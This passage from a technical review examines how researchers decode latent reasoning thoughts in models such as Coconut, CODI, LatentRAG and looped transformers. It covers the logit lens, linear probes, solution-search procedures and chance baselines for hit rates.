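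Dilgren and Wiegreffe print a reading of the same GPT-2 model on another problem, which asks what Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats 2 a day and 4 cost $5. The written solution is 2 × 30 = 60, 60 / 4 = 15, 5 × 15 = 75. Numbering the thoughts from 0, as in Carmen's table, the top token is 60 at thought 0 and 15 at thoughts 2, 4 and 6. Thought 1 decodes to 17, which is not in the solution, and thought 5 to the symbol that closes an equation in the training data. The printed tokens do not include the 30, 4 or 5 from the question, and 75 appears only when the model writes its answer. The absence of 75 from the thoughts is unsurprising, because the teacher's text in CODI's training leaves out the last written step.

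In a CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B, intermediate results appear at more predictable positions. Earlier work that Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise found that on three-step problems the model stores the first result in thought 2 and the second in thought 4. The test problems came from 20 templates filled with small numbers. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each current member recruits 2 people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, 8 + 16 = 24. The lens showed 8 at thought 2 and 16 at thought 4, while most other thoughts gave low-probability tokens with no obvious meaning. Across 1,000 such prompts, the two intermediate values had high probability at their positions even when the model's answer was wrong. Every template needed exactly two intermediate results, which makes a fixed layout easier to detect than it would be in a mixed set of problems. Patching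 experiments on the same model support a causal role for these two thoughts.

### Do the thoughts alternate between storing and computing?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Goyal and colleagues (2025) explain the gaps between results in the GPT-2 CODI model by proposing that one thought locates the operands of a step and the next calculates with them. The yogurt reading fits this pattern, with a result from the solution at every even-numbered thought and none at the odd-numbered ones. But the odd-numbered thoughts do not show the operands that they supposedly store. The lens therefore supports the claim that legible and illegible thoughts alternate, but other evidence is needed to show that the illegible ones store operands.

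The pattern also does not carry over to other models. The Llama CODI model has thoughts with and without results, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe see no clear alternation between them. They do not find the pattern in Coconut either. The start of Carmen's table looks as if the model stored two factors and then multiplied them, but thought 2 is unrecognisable, which breaks the pattern. Even in the GPT-2 CODI model, the alternation would be stronger evidence about latent reasoning if control models without latent reasoning did not show it.

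### Searching for a complete solution

Finding single results is easier than finding a whole solution in a workable order. Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search procedure for whole solutions and ran it on 1,194 GSM8k test problems, having dropped those whose written solution did not end in the correct answer. They call it backtracking because it starts at the answer and works backwards through the top ten tokens of each thought. For Carmen's problem (10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70) it goes like this:

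1. Check that 70 is among the top ten tokens where the model writes its answer. A correct answer passes automatically.
2. Look in the thoughts for the operands of the last step, 30 and 40. The 30 is at thought 1 and the 40 at thought 4.
3. For each of these numbers, look for its own operands at earlier thoughts. The 3 and the 10 are at thought 0, before the 30, and the 5 and the 8 are at thought 3, before the 40.
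4. Count the solution as found if every number has a place and every operand comes before its result.

The search ignores operators because they rarely appear in the thoughts. Two optional rules make it more lenient. One accepts other valid solutions to the same problem, taken from a companion dataset (a median of five solutions per problem, counting the original). The other accepts an operand that appears in the question even if it appears in no thought. In Carmen's problem, this rule leaves only 30 and 40 to find. In a two-step problem, it can leave a single number, which may appear anywhere among 70 tokens (ten at each of seven positions).

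The GPT-2 Coconut model passes the strictest version of the test, which requires the original solution and all operands to be in the thoughts, in 54% of its correct answers. Accepting alternative solutions raises this to 65%, and accepting operands from the question raises it to 93%. The table shows how often the search finds at least one valid solution, along with a baseline of unrelated solutions.

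| Cases searched | Operands must be in the thoughts | Operands may come from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2, correct answers | 65% | 93% |
| The other three models, correct answers | 8–17% | 65–71% |
| All four models, wrong answers | not given | 24–36% |
| Best of five unrelated solutions | not given | 2–8% |

The other three models are Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B and CODI on both GPT-2 and Llama. Their thoughts generally show intermediate results but not operands, which explains why the second rule matters so much for them. The missing operands don't imply worse reasoning, because attention can retrieve them from the question, so they don't need to be copied into a thought. Both CODI models are more accurate than the GPT-2 Coconut model, scoring 42.2% and 56.0% on the full test set against its 33.1%. The 93% therefore describes only the third of the problems that GPT-2 Coconut,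 the most legible of the four models, gets right.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used unrelated solutions to test whether almost any solution could be found when each thought is read as ten tokens. For each problem, they took five solutions of the same length from other problems and searched for those instead. Even the best of the five turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lists do not contain just any solution. But a solution to another problem mostly contains other numbers, so it is easy to reject. A harder baseline would combine the question's own numbers wrongly, for instance by adding Carmen's 10 and 5 minutes to get 15.

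The search finds a valid solution for 24% to 36% of wrong answers, well below the rate for correct answers. Part of this gap comes from the search procedure, which first requires the correct answer to be among the top ten tokens at the answer position. Only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong answers meet this requirement, depending on the model, so the search could not succeed for about half of them, whatever the model's latent thoughts contained.

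A single wrong answer can be more informative than the rates. In one problem, Bailey has $100 after receiving a $5 allowance every week for 8 weeks, and the model must work out how much she started with. The solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60, but the GPT-2 Coconut model answers 140. Its thoughts decode to 40 and then 140, and the correct 60 ranks sixth at the answer position. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model treated Bailey as losing $5 a week. The model seems to have got the first step right and then added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it.

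Longer solutions are harder to find by this method too. When operands from the question are allowed, the rate falls from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones for GPT-2 Coconut, and from 85% to 20% for GPT-2 CODI. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to a limit on the length of solution the models can maintain. But six thoughts also leave little room for five results, and a longer solution has more numbers that the search could miss.

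Some of the misses seem to be legible reasoning that differs from the written solution. In a problem about three people's crabs, the written solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. The GPT-2 Coconut model's thoughts show 36, 46 and 122 but no 76, as if it had added all three numbers at once. The companion dataset doesn't include this shortcut because its alternatives always have as many steps as the original. In another problem, the written solution expresses 30% as 30/100, but the search fails because the model's thoughts show a 30 and no 100.

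For these reasons Dilgren and Wiegreffe regard their rates as a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. The misses support that, but the rates can also be too high, because a number that is in a list for some other reason still counts as a find. This can happen more often when the rules are more lenient.

### What the lists leave out

With small numbers, the missing operators can be ambiguous, since 2 and 2 give 4 whether they are added or multiplied. Larger results usually narrow the choice, as Bailey's 140 does.

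Numbers that span several tokens cause a different problem. The lens can show only the first token of a number such as 35649, an example from Shen and colleagues. Numbers that it shows in full can also be ambiguous. In a recycling problem that Dilgren and Wiegreffe analyse, the solution requires 21, but the decoded thoughts contain 2100 and 210 instead. They think the model may have encoded 21 and the lens decoded it wrongly, or the model may have skipped 21 by combining two steps, and the lens output is compatible with both explanations.

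The lists also leave out some of the probability, and the amount depends on the model. On the median problem, the top ten tokens cover at least 90% of the probability in three of the four models, but the Llama CODI model needs about 5,000 tokens to cover the same share. Its legible results are the top entries of a broad distribution, and they are listed alongside fragments such as "cono" and "azzo". Dilgren and Wiegreffe used ten tokens for this model too, for consistency. With 5,000 tokens per thought, almost any number would count as present.

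### Forward chaining: reading a solution that nobody has written down

Backtracking requires knowing the solution in advance, and when the model's answer is wrong, the correct solution may not be the one to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore devised a second procedure, forward chaining, which starts from the thoughts and generates candidate calculations that could have produced them. It requires numbers that are each a single token and occur only once, so that it is clear which number to change in a test. This restriction left 460 of the 1,319 test problems.

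For each thought, the procedure takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. It tries all combinations of two or three operands with the four basic operations and keeps those that give this result. The operands may come from the question, earlier results or the top tokens of an earlier thought. Many formulas can give the same number, so each one has to pass a check, which the procedure runs three times. Each time, it changes one operand in the question, runs the model again, and tests whether the same thought now shows the number that the formula predicts.

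One of the printed examples comes from the Llama CODI model. Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, which makes 390. Thought 2 shows 17. Both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10 give 17, but they respond differently to changes in the question:

| Change to the question | Prediction of 5 + 22 − 10 | Prediction of 22 − 5 | Top whole number at thought 2 |
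|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

The longer formula passes only the first of its three checks. The formula 22 − 5 passes all three of its checks, which are the first two in the table and a third in which 22 is changed to 21 and the thought shows 16. The procedure verifies later steps in the same way. At thought 4, 22 + 17 = 39 passes three checks, and at the answer, 39 × 10 = 390 passes two. The procedure then works back from the answer, linking each step to the steps that supplied its operands. This produces a complete solution, which here matches the written one.

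A solution counts as verified only if each of its steps passes enough checks. For GPT-2 Coconut, the procedure finds a verified solution for 93% of correct answers if each step must pass at least one of three checks, 84% if it must pass two, and 67% if it must pass all three. The loosest rule is lenient enough to also accept 5 + 22 − 10 as an explanation of the 17. The strictest rule can reject a correct explanation, because a model may miscalculate the altered problem or arrange its steps differently. The procedure has therefore identified the right formulas for somewhere between 67% and 93% of the correctly answered problems.

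The method also relies on a model placing the same step at the same thought when only the numbers change. This was a reasonable assumption because the two results had fixed positions in the Llama CODI model. Verified solutions were less common for wrong answers than for correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points in GPT-2 Coconut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases and is then more likely to miscalculate. If so, the absence of a verifiable solution could be a sign that the answer is wrong.

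CODI's rates change by at most 8 points from GPT-2 to Llama, while Coconut's fall by up to 49. The Llama Coconut model answers only 35.7% of the test problems correctly, 9.6 points below the published figure for the same combination, so its rates may reflect this one training run more than larger Coconut models in general.

Even a verified solution does not establish the order in which the intermediate results were computed. In the medals problem, 39 is already the highest-ranked whole number at thought 1, one position before the 17 from which the assembled solution derives it. The procedure found no formula for this early 39, so the assembled solution uses the second 39, which appears after the 17. The expression 22 + 22 − 5 would give 39 without the 17, but it uses the 22 twice.

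### What observation alone can establish

Reading a thought with the lens can show that it contains a given number. Editing the questions shows that the number also depends on the right inputs in the right way, which rules out a fixed habit or a mere copy. The model must therefore have calculated the number by the time the thought left the top of the network. The readings do not show whether it did so at that position, at an earlier thought, or while processing the question.

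Observation alone cannot establish that the answer depends on the thought. If Carmen needs 11 minutes for a crossword instead of 10, thought 1 should change from 30 to 33 and the answer from 70 to 73. Both changes would occur if the model took the 33 from the thought and added 40. They would also occur if the model ignored the thought and recomputed 33 at the answer position, which can still attend to the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore call the evidence from backtracking correlational and do not claim that the model uses the solutions they extract. Separating the two cases requires changing the thought while keeping the question fixed.

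An error that appears in both the thoughts and the answer is more informative than a correct result that appears in both. When the medals question is changed to give Izzy 6 fewer medals instead of 5, the correct total for the two is 38, but thoughts 1 and 4 show 40 and the model answers 400. A correct, independent calculation from the question would have given 380, so the thoughts and the answer probably share the mistake. Both could still have got it from a common source, such as a faulty sum that the model computed once while reading the question. A correct intermediate result also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the same set of checks, when 22 medals is changed to 21, thought 4 shows the correct total of 37, but the model answers 367 instead of 370.

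The training data may also partly explain the favourable readings. Both methods train models on written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the lens may be ineffective on models less closely tied to language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. They defend the extracted solutions by comparing them to written chains of thought, which also do not always reflect a model's actual process but have still helped researchers detect misbehaviour.

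### Words and written steps

What counts as a correct reading is less clear in language tasks than in arithmetic, where each step has one expected token. Zheng and Worring (2026), in *LatentRAG*, study a model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents several times. Such systems normally write a thought and a search query before each search. LatentRAG, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, replaces this text with 4 hidden vectors for the thought and 16 for the query. The model computes each group in one pass from special marker tokens, whereas Coconut feeds each latent thought back in as the input at the next position. A retrieval model then uses the query vectors to fetch documents.

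Zheng and Worring applied the logit lens to these vectors and listed the top five tokens for each. In one example, the tokens from the first step relate to the author of the book *The Thing of It Is...*, and those from the second relate to the nationality of William Goldman, who wrote it. In the other, the tokens relate first to the magazine that Eugene Habecker chaired, then to the type of magazine *Christianity Today* is. The last vectors shift towards the final answer. The tokens follow the order of the searches, much as the numbers in Carmen's problem follow the order of the calculation.

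These are two examples, without a hit rate or a baseline. Zheng and Worring also conclude that one vector can hold a whole name such as "Christianity Today". The lens scores single tokens, so a reader has to assemble such a name from related entries in a list and assume that they form one concept. LatentRAG's training may also have helped, because one of its losses trains the model to reconstruct the written thought or query from the vectors. The vectors pass through a learned module first, so the loss requires them to carry the content of the text but not to align with vocabulary tokens.

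The content of latent thoughts is not always exact. When asked to name the dog in *Three Men in a Boat*, LatentRAG retrieves the right passage, but the trained decoder turns the thought into "Montmorencie" and the model answers "Montmoreiras" instead of "Montmorency". Zheng and Worring take such failures as a sign that latent representations may suit abstract concepts better than precise wording. In such a case, a list of related tokens could look convincing even though the exact name was already lost.

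In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compare hidden states instead of searching for expected tokens. They run an equivalent model on the written solution and record its final-layer state at the end of each step. For each step, they use a heuristic to match a few neighbouring latent thoughts to it, then average them. They compare the two sets of vectors in three ways.

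The first comparison uses centred kernel alignment, which is high when problems that lie close together in one set also lie close together in the other. Chang and colleagues report a strong alignment. Rotating one whole set does not change this measure, so it can be high even for thoughts that the lens cannot read. The second comparison trains a linear map to turn a latent average into the state for the written step. The map raises the cosine similarity to that state by 0.61 compared with the unmapped average. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the similarity before mapping was at most 0.39. The thoughts therefore seem to hold much of the same information as the written-step states, but in different directions.

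For the third comparison, Chang and colleagues apply the logit lens to the latent averages, and the top token matches the written step in 38% of cases. They describe this as robust and compare it with random guessing, which is a weak baseline because a random pick from many thousands of tokens is almost always wrong. Always guessing the most common token in written steps would be a fairer baseline. The averaging may have lowered the figure, because it can mix a thought that decodes well with neighbours that don't.

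Soft Thinking's inputs are mixtures of token embeddings, so they are guaranteed to yield legible tokens. For the nearly single-token mixtures in QwQ-32B, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the single-token version, an angle of about five degrees. These vectors are easy to read, but the result is mostly the token that the model would have written anyway.

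## Decoding studies where the state is an arbitrary symbol

The logit lens can reveal an intermediate state even when the state is an arbitrary symbol, a label that means something only within the task. In small models that have one output token per state, the lens often shows the right state at the right position. Readings are harder to interpret when the state is an invented name made of several tokens, and a state without any token cannot appear in the lens's list of tokens. Some weak readings come from models that fail the task and may contain no correct state to read.

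### States with their own tokens

Liang and Pan trained their three-layer CODI model on a task that repeats one calculation. The model receives a list of whole numbers x_1, x_2 and so on, and computes

s_1 = x_1

s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. Suppose the inputs are 7, 12 and 9. The first state is 7. The second is 7 × 12 + 1 = 85, which leaves 35, and the third is 35 × 9 + 1 = 316, which leaves 16. The answer is 16, and the only intermediate result is 35. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem because it applies the rule twice.

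Each state from 0 to 49 has its own token. The model trains on this task alone, without GPT-2's pretraining, so it has to learn from examples how the label "35" behaves. The teacher writes out the states one by one, and the student has six latent thoughts.

In two-hop problems, the lens gives the correct intermediate state a mean probability between 0.359 and 0.709, depending on the latent position. A uniform guess over the 50 states would give it 0.02. The means are averaged over layers, so they can't be converted into hit rates. A mean of 0.359 is possible whether the correct state ranks first in most problems or in little more than a third of them.

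Liang and Pan also trained a linear probe for each layer and position, using only problems that the model answered correctly. The probes recover the intermediate state, 35 in the example, almost perfectly at all six latent positions. They recover it as early as the second layer at the marker that opens the latent phase, so the model has computed it before producing its first thought. The last input, 9 in the example, is largely missing from the thoughts, but the probes recover it at the end marker and the answer position. The thoughts therefore seem to hold the 35 until the model combines it with the 9 at the answer position, and patching experiments on the same model support this.

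Three-hop problems have two intermediate states. The lens shows the first from early in the latent phase and the second most clearly near the end marker. Most of the training runs showed this sequence, but in some only the second state was readable.

With four or more hops, only the last intermediate state is reliably readable, sometimes together with the one before it. In one five-hop example, the fourth state appears in the early thoughts and the fifth towards the end. Liang and Pan also looked for the missing states at the input positions and did not find them. On 31-hop problems, they varied the number of latent thoughts from 1 to 20 and, in separate runs, used up to seven layers. The pattern stayed much the same, so a shortage of latent positions doesn't explain the missing states.

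### When a model can do without the early states

Liang and Pan explain this by pointing out that many steps of the task erase information. Multiplying by 12 modulo 50 merges pairs of states. For example, 7 and 32 both lead to 35, because 7 × 12 + 1 = 85 and 32 × 12 + 1 = 385 both leave a remainder of 35 when divided by 50. In general, for an input x, d different states lead to each possible result, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and 50. For x = 10, the 50 possible states lead to only five results (1, 11, 21, 31 and 41). If the last input is 10, the model needs only enough information to identify which of five groups the previous state belongs to.

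Of the 49 possible inputs, 20 share no factor with 50 and merge no states. The probability that the last k inputs are all among these 20 is (20/49)^k, which is about 7% for k = 3. A merging step therefore nearly always occurs close to the end, and the answer depends largely on the last few inputs and a coarse summary of everything before them. Liang and Pan call such a task compressible. A model can solve it without tracking every early state exactly, which would explain why the lens shows only the late ones.

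A prime modulus removes this shortcut. No input shares a factor with 41, so distinct states stay distinct at every step and the answer depends on the whole list of inputs. With this modulus, the last intermediate state is no longer readable in the thoughts, and there is no reliable trace of the intermediate state even in two-hop problems.

However, the model also usually fails the task when the modulus is prime. Across problems of different lengths, it answers 8.67% correctly for modulus 41, compared with 43.95% for modulus 50 and 91.07% for modulus 48. A model of the same size that writes out its steps scores 100% for modulus 41. If a model rarely reaches the right answer, it may never have computed the right intermediate states, in which case no decoding method could find them. The prime-modulus results are therefore evidence about what CODI can learn, but they provide little evidence about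 whether the lens can read arbitrary symbols.

Accuracy depends on the size of the mergers as well as their frequency. Modulus 46 isn't prime, and slightly more than half of its inputs merge states, yet the model scores only 16.74%. Since 46 is 2 × 23, nearly all of those inputs are even, and multiplying by an even number erases only whether the state was odd or even. The state's remainder modulo 23 survives every step except multiplication by 23. Most of the problem therefore behaves as if the modulus were prime, which fits the low accuracy.

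Training on written steps also affects the readings. When Liang and Pan removed CODI's matching loss from 31-hop training, the last intermediate state remained readable. When they also removed the teacher's loss, so that the model never learned to write the states, the thoughts no longer reliably encoded it. One would expect this if the latent thoughts get their token directions from written steps, but the model may also have stopped computing the state once it was no longer trained to.

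### Arbitrary functions in place of arithmetic

To check whether these results depend on arithmetic, Liang and Pan replaced the formula with lookup tables. They used 50 states and a library of eight functions, each of which maps every state to a randomly assigned next state. Each input gives a starting state and a list of functions to apply in order. The library is the same in training and testing, so the model can learn the tables, but it cannot infer where a function sends state 13 from where that function sends state 12.

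Some of the functions are permutations, which send different states to different results, and the others are many-to-one. A function with five possible results reduces 50 possible states to five, and no later step can recover the lost distinctions. Liang and Pan varied the proportion of permutations in the library and applied the lens to the thoughts.

| Number of functions applied | Some or all functions are many-to-one | All functions are permutations |
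|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | All intermediate states readable | All intermediate states readable |
| 5 | All readable if no function is a permutation, otherwise mainly the late ones | Sequence no longer readable |
| 7 or 9 | Mainly the last state | Last state no longer readable |

(For libraries without permutations, Liang and Pan also write that the full sequence persists beyond five functions, which conflicts with their description of the longer problems.)

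The short permutation problems are the clearest evidence that the lens can read states that are arbitrary symbols. The states have no numerical relation to one another and the task offers no compression, yet the lens shows them in order. The same model design gives no readable sequence on longer problems with the same symbols, so the difference must come from length and compressibility. This holds whether the longer problems make the model lose track of the state or store it in another form.

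The lookup-table task covers any system with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for each operation, such as the three balls that change places between three boxes. Because each swap is a permutation of the six arrangements, long sequences of swaps are of the incompressible kind.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same few layers repeatedly. It has no separate latent thoughts, but it too computes intermediate states without writing them out. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied two versions with three layers each. In their main task, a form of pointer chasing, the model receives a starting entity and a list of relations, each leading from one entity to another, and has to name the entity at the end. Every entity has its own token, and training uses only the final answers.

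One version receives the original input again at every pass and gives its answer at a fixed position after the last relation. Liang and colleagues applied the lens at this position after each pass, on 32 problems longer than any in training. The top token in the whole vocabulary was always the correct next entity. Accuracy for the same entity was close to zero at the positions of the relations the model was then using. Reading only those positions would have suggested that the model's states were illegible.

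This version's training may explain why the answer position is so readable. The model always has to answer at this position, after three passes for a problem with two relations and after four passes for a problem with three. The loss therefore trains the position to hold a decodable entity after different numbers of passes, even though it never supervises the intermediate entities within a problem.

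That explanation does not apply to the other version, which receives the input only once. It stores each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that leads to it, where the model never has to produce an answer. The lens reads these entities with peak mean probabilities of about 0.95 to 1.00 within the training range and 0.90 to 0.92 for the two steps beyond it. This version has tied matrices, which may, as in GPT-2, make states more likely to resemble token embeddings even when the loss does not require it.

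The looped models also help interpret the weak readings from CODI. On the arithmetic task with modulus 50, the version with a fixed answer position can solve longer problems than it saw in training, although the lens recovers the earlier states only weakly. When the same version succeeds on incompressible tasks, such as modulus 11 or a library of permutations, the lens recovers a much more complete sequence. In Liang and Pan's CODI models, the readings disappeared on long incompressible problems. Both results fit the compressibility account, because a model has to keep all the states apart to solve such a task, and one that fails may have no correct states for the lens to recover.

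### Invented names made of several tokens

The categories in ProsQA, such as "brimpus", are arbitrary too, but GPT-2 represents each name with several tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues decoded the thoughts of a fine-tuned GPT-2 Coconut model on 300 of these problems. At each step they divided the rescaled probabilities of the problem's categories among four groups: the correct next category, its wrong neighbours (categories one link away that lead off the correct path), the final target, and the rest.

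In problems with five steps, the final target has the largest share at every reading. But in a GPT-2 model that writes its steps, the correct next category leads during the early steps and the target leads only at the end. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the Coconut model finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it through the thoughts. Hao and colleagues had interpreted their own ProsQA results as a search along several branches.

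The lens returns a meaningful symbol here, but it is the answer rather than the next step, so a low hit rate for the intermediate categories would be misleading. Removing the thoughts hardly changes accuracy, which supports the idea that the model takes a shortcut. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* also warns that a thought can be decodable even when the reasoning doesn't depend on it.

Rescaling the probabilities into shares hides how much probability the categories have in total. If the target had 0.6% of the full distribution and all other categories together had 0.4%, the target's share would be 60%, even though the lens gave 99% of the probability to unrelated tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also do not specify how they score a name that spans several tokens, which matters when category names begin with the same fragment.

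The choice of candidates also affects the result on PrOntoQA, where the model has to answer "True" or "False" rather than name the target category. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared the problem's categories, about 80% of the probability went to categories other than the target, the correct next step and its neighbours. When they compared only "True" and "False", the correct label had about 93% just before the latent phase, about 60% during it, and more again afterwards. An uninformed reading would give 50% with two candidates, so the latent thoughts favour the correct label only slightly.

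The shortcut does not cover every ProsQA problem. In 17 of 500 test problems, the Coconut model was right with its thoughts and wrong without them. On these, the target's share was only about 25% to 35%, and unrelated categories had about 70%. The thoughts may have helped on these problems, but the lens didn't show them as a sequence of correct next steps.

### A 40-token vocabulary

The small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch solve a simplified ProsQA in which each category is one of 40 tokens. At the intermediate steps, the two-layer models divide the probability mainly between the correct next category, which gets the largest share, and its wrong neighbours. This holds with or without earlier training on written solutions.

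Any of three differences could explain the change by making the next category easier to read. The names are simpler, the models were not pretrained on general text, and their loss, unlike Coconut's original one, trains the thoughts at each step to predict the next category.

Deeper models trained from scratch, with eight or twelve layers, still use single-token categories. In these models, the target appears early and the lens shows no progression through the intermediate categories, much as in the fine-tuned GPT-2. The target can therefore dominate even when each category name is a single token. Depth may let a model compute the answer before the latent phase, regardless of how many tokens the names have.

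Entropy at the latent positions also differs between the two kinds of model, though Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show it only in plots. It is close to zero in the fine-tuned GPT-2, but in the two-layer model it is higher than in the corresponding model with written steps. For scale, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats (natural-log units), and an even spread over 40 tokens gives 3.69. The entropy values printed in the paper, 0.10 and 0.18 nats, are for Soft Thinking's token mixtures, not Coconut's thoughts.

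*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) is more pessimistic about Coconut's thoughts. It plots them with the vocabulary embeddings, finds them far away, and concludes that they are mostly placeholders that encode little one can interpret directly. But distance doesn't determine the lens score. A vector that points in the same direction as the row for "30" but is ten times as long lies far from that row, yet it gives "30" a very high logit. The plot therefore can't replace a count of how often the expected symbol ranks near the top.

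### States without a token

When no token names a state, the lens can at best show it indirectly. The compressibility account implies such states. If the last input in Liang and Pan's task is 10, the model needs only the previous state's group, such as the states that end in 2 or 7. No token stands for this group, so a search for the exact state would fail even if the model stored the group perfectly. Codes for an item's position in the question or its role in a link would pose the same problem.

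Liang and colleagues found another kind of unnamed information in their looped models, namely whether the model can still use what a position holds. In the version that takes in the input only once, the model can use a newly computed entity in the next step. After further passes, the entity still ranks first under the lens in 96.9% of cases, but the model can hardly use it any more. When the researchers moved this older state to a later position, the entity that should follow scored 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a freshly computed state.

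They then computed a direction that separates fresh states from older ones. Adding it to an old state raised the score of the next entity to 0.698, and subtracting it from a fresh state lowered the score to 0.031. The lens identifies the correct entity in the old state, so a reader who looks only at the top token would miss the change.

The version with a fixed answer position has a similar signal for relations. For each of several positions, Liang and colleagues took a relation's hidden state when the model was about to use it and subtracted the same relation's state two passes later. The average difference is a direction that stands for "not yet used". In problems longer than those in training, replacing a relation's state with its later, used state cut the accuracy of that step to 9.4%. Adding the direction brought accuracy back to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length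 had no effect.

These experiments show that a model can depend on a variable that has no name in the vocabulary, and that researchers can find it if they know which states to compare. The experiments do not show that Coconut or CODI uses the same signals. Looped transformers update all positions on every pass, so they need some way to mark progress along the input. A Coconut or CODI model instead adds a new position for each thought.

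### What counts as a low hit rate

There is little direct evidence that hit rates are low on symbol-tracking tasks. Liang and Pan's permutation task comes closest for CODI, but they report probabilities averaged over layers, not top-k rates. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report shares among a problem's categories. Studies of the looped models do report top-1 rates, which are high at the right position. None of these studies shows how often, in general, arbitrary symbols appear among the top five or ten tokens of a Coconut or CODI thought.

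Any such figure would need to be compared with chance. A reading that ranked n candidates at random would place the expected candidate among the first k with probability k/n.

| Candidates ranked | Top 1 by chance | Top 5 by chance | Top 10 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's full vocabulary (50,257) | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 50 states | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| 40 tokens | 2.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 23 entities and categories (ProsQA average) | 4.3% | 21.7% | 43.5% |

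Latent reasoning adds three markers to GPT-2's vocabulary, bringing it to 50,260 tokens (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*). The chance of a top-ten hit is still 0.02%.

A top-ten rate of 15% is therefore about 750 times the chance level if the lens ranks the full vocabulary, but below the chance level if it ranks only 50 states. The chance level also rises when a hit at any latent position counts. With six thoughts and independent random rankings of 50 states, the expected state would be in the top ten at least once in 74% of cases (1 − 0.8⁶). With the full vocabulary, the figure would be about 0.12%.

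Researchers should report both rankings, because each can miss something the other shows. As in the earlier example of red and blue, a top-ten list from the full vocabulary can leave out a state that ranks first among the candidates.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the top ten tokens of every thought are drawn from the 50 state tokens, but which ten they are has nothing to do with the problem. The correct state would be among them 20% of the time, a thousand times the chance level for the full vocabulary. The thoughts would indicate that the model is dealing with states, but not which state it has reached. Ranking only the 50 states would reveal this, because the chance level there is also 20%.

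Random ranking is a lenient baseline, since the lens may rank some states highly in every problem, for instance because their tokens have rows with large norms in the unembedding matrix. Scoring each thought against the correct state of a different problem from the same task would account for this.

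## Comparing the logit lens with other ways of reading the same state

A low hit rate can mean that a state does not contain the expected result, or that it contains the result in a form the logit lens does not show. Researchers can distinguish these cases by applying a second reading method to the same state. If a linear probe finds the result where the lens does not, the state contains the result, but either it lies off the token directions or unrelated tokens outrank it. If both methods fail, researchers still can't tell which case applies. The cleanest comparisons come from ordinary transformers that write text. Fewer comparisons exist for latent reasoning models, and some of those change the model as well as the reading method.

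### Addition in Qwen3-4B

A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix and adds a constant, which gives a score for each possible label. Researchers choose the labels and fit the matrix to states whose correct labels they know. The logit lens has the same form apart from the normalisation, but it uses the model's output matrix instead of one fitted to the quantity of interest.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied a probe and the logit lens to Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model, while it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the sum one digit at a time. For each digit, they checked at every layer whether each method gave the correct one.

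| Layers | Linear probe | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 23 | Near chance (10%) | Near chance |
| 24 to 29 | Above 90% | Low |
| 30 to 36 | High | Rises to match the probe |

(The caption of the corresponding plot says above 80% from about layer 24, not above 90%.)

Wen and colleagues take the gap as proof that the digit first lies in directions unrelated to the vocabulary and that the top layers then rotate it into place. Low accuracy alone does not quite prove this, because the state could already slightly favour the right digit while other tokens outrank it, just as "the" and "and" outranked the right colour in the earlier example with "red" and "blue". A lens restricted to the ten digit tokens would separate the two explanations.

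The gap also closes before the top layer, where most studies decode latent thoughts. The result therefore shows that a model can hold a digit for several layers in a form that the lens does not reveal, but not that latent thoughts do the same at the top layer.

Even at the top layer, probes recover information that the lens misses. When the model adds three numbers, the carry into a column is 0, 1 or 2. It can write a 3 when the column's own digits add up to 3 with no carry, 2 with a carry of 1, or 1 with a carry of 2 (ignoring tens). Probes identify the carry in 96.8% of cases and the last digit of the column's own sum in 98.6%. The states that produce a 3 form a separate cluster for each carry, but all three clusters lie around the direction of "3". The colour example was invented, but here a trained model keeps a second variable alongside the token it is about to write.

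### Counting in Qwen3-8B

Garcia's counting study, which found the count along a direction nearly perpendicular to the digit rows, also compares a probe with the lens on the same states. Qwen3-8B reads a passage and has to say how many cats are in it. The correct count is 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12, equally often. Garcia averages the hidden states at the positions where the cats appear. A linear regressor on this average accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the true counts (R² = 0.997). At its best layer, the lens ranks the right number first in only 23.4% of prompts, while always guessing the same count would be right in about 17%.

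An R² and a hit rate are not directly comparable, and no single position in the network holds the averaged state. The comparison is fairer at the last position of the prompt, where a probe at layer 2 gives the correct count after rounding in 96.0% of cases (in a separate set of prompts with counts from 1 to 9), while the lens peaks at 41.6% at layer 26. Part of the gap arises because Qwen3 writes each digit as its own token, so the lens cannot show 12 as one token, but only about a sixth of the prompts have that count.

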